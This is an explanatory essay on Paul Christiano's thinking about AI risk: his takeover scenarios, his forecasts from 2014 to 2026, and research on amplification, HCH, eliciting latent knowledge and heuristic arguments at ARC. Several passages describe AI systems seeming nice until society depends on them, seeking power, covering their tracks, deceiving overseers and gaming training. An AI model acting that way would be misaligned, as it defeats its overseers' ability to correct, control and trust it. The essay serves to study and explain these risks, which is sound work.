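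This closely resembles what he wrote in 2014, though he then described machines pursuing goals because they were easy to specify, rather than goals that are easy to measure. Automated corporations are among his examples both times. Christiano wrote that none of the concerns in the 2019 post were novel, but he did not mention the blog, so the connection between the two is also an inference.

He also described a sudden failure, which he called "going out with a bang". Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence for its own sake has reason to perform well in order to gain more. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for all such systems. They might behave well until society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack.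 After that, they would gain nothing by cooperating. Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems like this. He thought it very plausible that it would by default, but he also saw a chance that AI would learn to do roughly the right thing before it could deceive people in this way.

Both stories assume that AI has already spread widely through the economy. Christiano wrote that if takeoff was fast enough, he expected the same problems to play out inside one laboratory, closer to the stereotype of a powerful system that takes its creators by surprise. In his 2021 interview with Filan, he was still worried about slow change. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees and then being unable to undo the decision, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be against it.

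### The forecasts from 2014 to 2026

Christiano has made numerical estimates about many different events. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, he estimated that failing to align AI made the future about 10 percent worse in expectation. That could mean a 10 percent chance of losing all of the future's value or a 20 percent chance of losing half. The estimate excludes other risks from AI. He started from a low estimate because few problems can be this bad. If a hundred separate problems each destroyed a tenth of the future's value, less than one part in 30,000 would remain. He also saw several independent ways to avoid the harm: the problem might not exist, ordinary effort might fix it, researchers might find a theoretical solution, or people might refuse to build dangerous systems.

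In "My views on 'doom'" (2023), he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with 15 points for systems that humans build and 7 for systems that AI builds later. He also gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That total combines the 22 points for takeover, 9 for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for mistakes such as a permanent dystopia.

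| Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Human-level AI in his lifetime | More than 1 in 5 |
| August 2019 | Average share of the future's value lost by failing to align AI | About 10% (an expected loss) |
| 2023, "doom" post | AI takeover, at any time | 22% |
| 2023, comment on that post | Takeover by AI that humans build, if nobody tries to prevent it | About 50% |
| 2023, Patel interview | AI that could build a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
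| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| November 2026, Patel interview | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| November 2026, Patel interview | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year |
| November 2026, lecture | Takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50%, no date given |

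The two one-year figures from autumn 2026 are the easiest to compare, since a takeover and an irreversible loss of control are nearly the same event. The estimate more than doubled in two months, from 4 percent to about 10 percent. Some of that increase may be noise. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next, which would multiply the odds by about four, while the 2026 change multiplied them by less than three. He also said in September 2026 that his numbers were only a way to communicate how big he thought the problem was.

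His 2023 estimate of the chance of a takeover has no deadline, so it should be higher than any estimate for the next few years. In September 2026 he put the chance of a takeover within three years at 15 percent, about two thirds of the 2023 figure. This suggests that he came to see the danger as much closer, but not necessarily as much more likely overall.

Christiano gave the two 50 percent estimates under similar but not identical conditions. In 2023 he assumed that nobody tried to avoid a takeover, and in 2026 that developers took the fastest and easiest route. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, presents the later figure as a forecast for the next year or so. But the sentence Wilkins quotes has no date, and even odds of a takeover within a year would be hard to reconcile with a one in three chance of superintelligence. In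 the same lecture, Christiano gave "maybe 20 percent" to a broader event within a year, in which AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally.

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that captures most of a star's energy, which Christiano took to mean about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. He told Patel that building one by 2030 would probably require AI to be doing human jobs within three or four years, or by about 2027. In 2023, then, he gave roughly 15 percent to such an early arrival, and in November 2026 he gave a third to superintelligence by late 2027. He said the 2023 numbers were six to nine months old when he quoted them, and that the reasoning he had just gone through pointed to something like 60 percent by 2040 instead of 40, though he did not know which he would endorse.

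The 2014 and 2019 rows can't be compared with any of the others, because human-level AI in his lifetime is a much weaker condition than superintelligence within a year, and an expected loss of value is different from the probability of an event.

### What changed his mind

Christiano says he now considers the danger more urgent. In September, he wrote that he now believed there was a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term. In the November interview, he told Patel that a hypothetical future risk had become "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months".

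In his September statement, Christiano gave two reasons. The first is that AI may soon be able to do all AI research, which he thought could happen in anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better AI researchers. Within six months, this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared nearly a decade earlier. He believed this much progress would lead to superintelligence. The second reason is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this problem was no longer just theoretical.

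At his first Hinton Lecture in Toronto on 10 November, Christiano described the trajectory of the previous three to six months as extremely alarming. Gibbs (2026) quotes him in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* as saying that the field had seen roughly what he would expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts Christiano's new predictions among the reactions to a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

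In 2019 he told AI Impacts what kind of evidence would change his views. One example was an AI that behaved well to gain people's trust while planning to betray them later, despite some effort by its makers to prevent this. The incidents he cited in 2026 seem to be related evidence, since he connected them with agents undermining human control and covering their tracks, though he did not himself link them to his 2019 remarks.

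The texts suggest that he has also come to put more weight on sudden loss of control. The 2014 and 2019 posts mostly describe humans gradually losing influence across a whole economy. In 2026 he worried about an intelligence explosion, and he argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might be too capable for people to control. He had already made an exception for a fast takeoff in 2019, but by 2026 he seems to have thought it more likely that the exception would apply.

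By his 2018 test, superintelligence by late 2027 would probably mean a fast takeoff. World output has been growing by about 3 percent a year, so for takeoff to count as slow, a four-year doubling would have to start almost immediately and finish before output first doubled in a single year. That is possible if superintelligence takes several years to affect the economy, but it seems unlikely. At the time of the Yudkowsky debate, he gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance. If he now gives the same chance to superintelligence within a year, his overall probability of a fast takeoff has presumably risen, since takeoff could also be fast if it starts later.

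The 2026 warning is based on the same feedback loop he described in 2014. Back then he was excited about a radical speedup in technology, and thought people were unlikely to prevent it and would do harm if they did. He now wants developers to pause part of their research, and believes reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. In 2014 he hoped for coordination only against the spread of alien values, because he thought people could prevent that without giving up much growth. If AI research speeds up as he now fears, people may have to slow growth itself to keep control over which values spread.

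## Which early ideas went into iterated amplification and ARC's research?

Rational Altruist warned that machines with alien values might come to control much of the future, but its posts offered no technical way to prevent this. In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that concern for the far future had led him to work on alignment. He had asked what in today's world could change the long-run path of civilisation, and his two main answers were extinction and the mix of values that powerful agents pursue. He described this mix as "sticky" because such agents entrench themselves and are hard to remove. He thought it was most likely to change when people handed decisions over to AI. The 2014 posts contain the same reasoning.

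### From an ideal judge to an ordinary one

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, posted on his more technical blog, Ordinary Ideas, Christiano (2012) tried to write down a goal that a very powerful AI could pursue without causing a disaster. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what people would want after reflection, instead of a list of goals. Christiano's procedure starts with a mathematical model of a particular person, fitted to detailed data about their brain. This simulated person gets vast computing power and as much time to think as they like, then writes down a formula that scores possible futures. The AI's goal is to make the score as high as possible. It treats the formula as the unknown answer to a hard mathematical question and acts on its best guess, so nobody has to run the simulation.

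Christiano said that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it would not obviously do something terrible. He did not think it was an adequate solution.

By December 2014, when he wrote "Approval-directed agents", he had two complaints about such schemes. One was that the ideal judge has to be intelligent enough to evaluate the entire future of the universe, which is far more than the first powerful machines will need. The other was that the process might change the judge. Someone who thinks for ages inside a thought experiment may stop caring about the real world, or decide that they live in a simulation. He put much more trust in the opinion a person would form after thinking for a few hours at a desk.

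His new design has a machine, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano later formalised this in *Abstract approval-direction* as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* a good action upon reflection. The definition still relies on reflection, as it did in 2012, but the human now has to evaluate only one action at a time.

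Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives a safe detour 0.999, because it takes only a little longer, Arthur takes the detour.

Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and Hugh soon notices, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. But Arthur does only what looks good to both of them, so he will not play a brilliant chess move if Hugh would think it was bad. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with a simple machine and a simple overseer and improving both in parallel, which became the central idea of iterated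 amplification.

In 2014 Christiano thought that a search that tries many possible agents and keeps those that perform well probably could not produce an approval-directed agent. He also thought AI was unlikely to come from such a search. He later added a note to the post saying that he no longer agreed, and that this kind of search, including the method that trains neural networks, could probably produce one.

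This led him to write "Prosaic AI alignment" in November 2016. Prosaic AI is AI that replicates human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano gave it more than a 10 percent chance, and argued that researchers should concentrate on it because they could start immediately. As in his 2019 account of trial and error, nobody knew how to write a score that captured what people want. He imagined an automated company that maximises profit and learns to manipulate governments as well as to make cheaper widgets. The example closely resembles the autonomous PepsiCo of 2014, but he did not mention that earlier example, so the link is an inference.

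Ten years later, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), he called the post a good description of 2026. He also said that in 2016 he had underrated scientific understanding of AI systems compared with inventing new methods, and that most alignment work should now go into understanding.

### How amplification works

An overseer who stays ahead of the machine needs help, and Christiano proposed to get it from the machine itself. The cycle has four steps:

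1. Train a model to answer questions as a person would.
2. Give the person a harder question and 10 copies of the model. The person splits the question, hands out the parts and combines the answers.
3. Train a new model to give the same final answer directly.
4. Replace the 10 copies with copies of the new model, and repeat.

For example, the question might be whether a town should build a bridge. The person could ask one copy about traffic, another about the soil and a third about cost. If the person asks 10 copies in all, each of those asks 10 more, and so on for four levels below the person, the answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 answering steps.

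Training removes the need to run the whole tree. After one round, the new model does the work of a person and 10 copies of the previous model, or 11 steps. A person with 10 copies of the new model can do the work of 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 steps, and two more rounds bring the total to 1,111 and then 11,111. The person never has to combine more than 10 answers at once. These totals hold if each new model perfectly reproduces the work of the team that trained it.

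In January 2016, Christiano named the idealised version of the tree "Humans Consulting HCH", or HCH. Each person in it can consult further copies of the same person, who can consult copies of their own. He called HCH the best way he knew to specify a human's enlightened judgment precisely. The 2012 procedure had the same purpose but relied on one mind reflecting for an immense time, whereas HCH relies on many minds that each think briefly. He did not compare the two in that post, so the link between them is also an inference.

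HCH works only if people can split hard thinking into short pieces. One commenter guessed that ten levels of people, each with ten helpers and one day to work, could get from no calculus to general relativity. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Another commenter doubted it because nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day. Christiano and his colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on relatively simple tasks and with several simplifications, so the test was too easy to settle whether hard thinking can be split this way.

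### Can errors escape?

In his 2018 objections, Yudkowsky agreed that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but he expected training to produce imperfect imitations whose flaws people could not see. For example, someone might ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and get one that also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Tests could easily confirm that the program solves cubes, but it would be hard to rule out hidden behavior like this.

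Flaws like this could matter a great deal in a large tree. If each of the 11,111 steps independently had a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one would be about 67 percent. Yudkowsky also doubted that good parts make a good whole, because a worker who understands only a fragment of a plan cannot tell whether the plan is good or evil.

Christiano accepted that these were real difficulties and that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hoped to keep those out at every step, so that an imperfect imitation would be less capable without being hostile. He did not claim that a system is aligned whenever its parts are. His approach needed two further tools, which nobody had built. "Informed oversight" would let a smarter overseer look into a weaker model's reasoning and recognise when an action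 has a hidden purpose. Other techniques would have to find the rare situations in which a model behaves badly. He wrote that if someone convinced him either tool was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

That year he also offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. Wei Dai won $5,000 in the contest, *Prize for probable problems*, for a post and discussion about how hard it is to learn in small pieces to be corrigible, which roughly means being willing to help and accept correction. Skills can be hard to split up too. An experienced translator may know that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to say why, and that knowledge is lost if each helper sees only a few words. Christiano proposed breaking tasks down anyway and accepting that the overseer would lose some abilities.

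### Two connections to the blog

In his August 2014 post on the impacts of machine intelligence, Christiano doubted that people could keep making all the important decisions with the help of ever more elaborate machine assistants. He asked readers to imagine some of the world's 7 billion people managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. Even if everyone helped, each person would have to manage the equivalent of 1,000 workers, and then 10,000. He expected the machines that people left alone to outnumber and outperform the ones they managed closely.

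Amplification looks like an attempt to make such management possible, because the overseer's ability grows along with the workers'. This is an inference, as Christiano does not seem to have made the connection himself. He also kept part of the earlier doubt, telling 80,000 Hours that by the end of training the person's role becomes "kind of minimal" and copies of the AI do most of the overseeing. Amplification therefore gives people a reason to trust the supervisors, provided that every earlier round went well, but it doesn't let them supervise trillions of workers directly.

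The second connection is competitiveness, the requirement that an aligned system cost little more and perform little worse than an unaligned one. In 2014 Christiano thought society was very unlikely to give up cheap automation, because living people would lose too much. In 2016 he argued similarly about safety that if everyone agrees to use deliberately limited AI, anyone who cheats gains an advantage, and even a few cheats may rapidly overtake the rest. He told Yudkowsky that a method making AI ten times slower would be almost totally doomed. The page *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* includes both aims in its description of his later blog, with the phrase "safe, efficient AI systems".

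In the 2018 interview he said competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem. But he guessed that without competition the problem might still be a third as large, because most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical. That is close to what he wrote in 2014, but he did not refer to the blog, so this link is also an inference. In 2014, though, he had looked to coordination to contain alien values, whereas competitiveness is meant to make alignment succeed even where coordination fails.

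### Why he turned to theory

After leaving OpenAI to return to theory, Christiano described his theoretical approach in *My research methodology*. He called an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most possible ways to prevent this depend on what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. He wanted a method that would work however those facts turned out.

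ARC therefore rejected any algorithm if its researchers could think of a plausible story about how it would eventually break down. This let them rule out most ideas on paper. ARC acknowledged that the approach might completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. The ELK report presents the method as a dialogue between a Builder, who proposes solutions, and a Breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats this as a cooperative game between researchers. One critic complained that it leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring only a tiny and contorted set of solutions. This is a serious objection if ordinary methods would work on the models people actually build, but it matters less for a project meant as a backup.

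Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI knows this because it predicted the thief's actions, but the people watching the screen still see a diamond. They want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there and get a true answer.

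The obvious approach, training the model on questions whose answers people already know, lets two very different strategies score perfectly. The model can put its own knowledge into words, or it can predict what a person watching the screen would believe and say that. Both strategies give the same answers whenever the person is right, so no number of these examples can show which one the model has learned. They differ only when the person is wrong, as with the picture in the vault. The second strategy may even be easier to learn, since the model only has to predict human beliefs.

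Christiano had noticed a simpler form of this in 2014. Hugh might rate an action highly because he did not understand it, and a machine that maximised his ratings might find and take that action. Informed oversight was an attempt to solve this problem, and ELK isolates the part that concerns hidden knowledge. The idea that this later work grew out of the 2014 observation is again an inference from the texts.

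### Explaining a model instead of testing it

ARC now hopes to use heuristic arguments to find out why a model behaves as it does. These arguments are estimates that assume two things are independent until somebody shows a connection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, illustrates the idea with the question of what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors.

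Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52 percent because it assumes the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A heuristic estimate starts from one half and treats each number as independent of the others, so the 1,000 results change only their own tiny part of the total. This gives about 50.000002 percent, which is much closer to the truth. If independence turns out to be a bad assumption, ARC expects there to be a reason, and wants to correct the estimate by taking that reason into account.

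This could matter for rare disasters, which may never appear in a test. A model might cause a catastrophe only when two conditions hold, each with a probability of one in 100,000. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe happens once in 10 billion cases, far too rarely for testers to find by chance. But if the model has learned something that makes them occur together, the catastrophe may be much more likely, and the estimate has to include that link. ARC wants to find such links by watching the model during training. Inspecting it afterward may be too late, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the finished code except what the program does.

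Researchers would then train the model to make the estimated probability of catastrophe as small as possible. ARC also had a more direct plan for ELK. If people understood why a model's answers usually looked good, they could flag an answer that looked good for a different reason. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one. If someone put a picture of a diamond in front of the lens, the camera would still show a diamond, but for a different reason.

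The results so far cover only a small part of this. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network, and for most settings of the network's weights it is more efficient than running the network on random inputs. But trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and according to the same account ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use that structure. ARC has mostly put off work on the plan to flag answers that look good for the wrong reason, because nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

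ARC also needs to decide what behaviour to reward, the question Christiano tried to answer in 2012. He considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. He still finds a modest form of indirect normativity plausible, in which an AI acts on the user's current preferences and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The AI would have to make the world better, as the user would eventually judge it, without manipulating that judgment.

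In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the research as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. For example, people can see that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves most maths problems of a certain type, but they cannot yet predict its success rate by analysing how it works. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of a takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20 percent to 19.6, which he considers a good result for a small organisation. If the bet fails, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

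### His judgement in autumn 2026

In one post, Christiano called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan in case more ordinary methods fail. He estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He added that developers could also apply the methods badly even if they remain sound in principle. In September 2026, he wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment.

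In the November interview, as Patel summarises it, Christiano thought that better grading of models' work, and fixes for the tricks they use to earn reward, would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He also does not expect the approaches to fail independently, which limits how much combining them would help. If they did, two approaches that each had a 40 percent chance of working would give a 64 percent chance that at least one worked. But he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that very capable models may learn to game their training however developers set it up, in which case every attempt to shape what they learn would fail at once.
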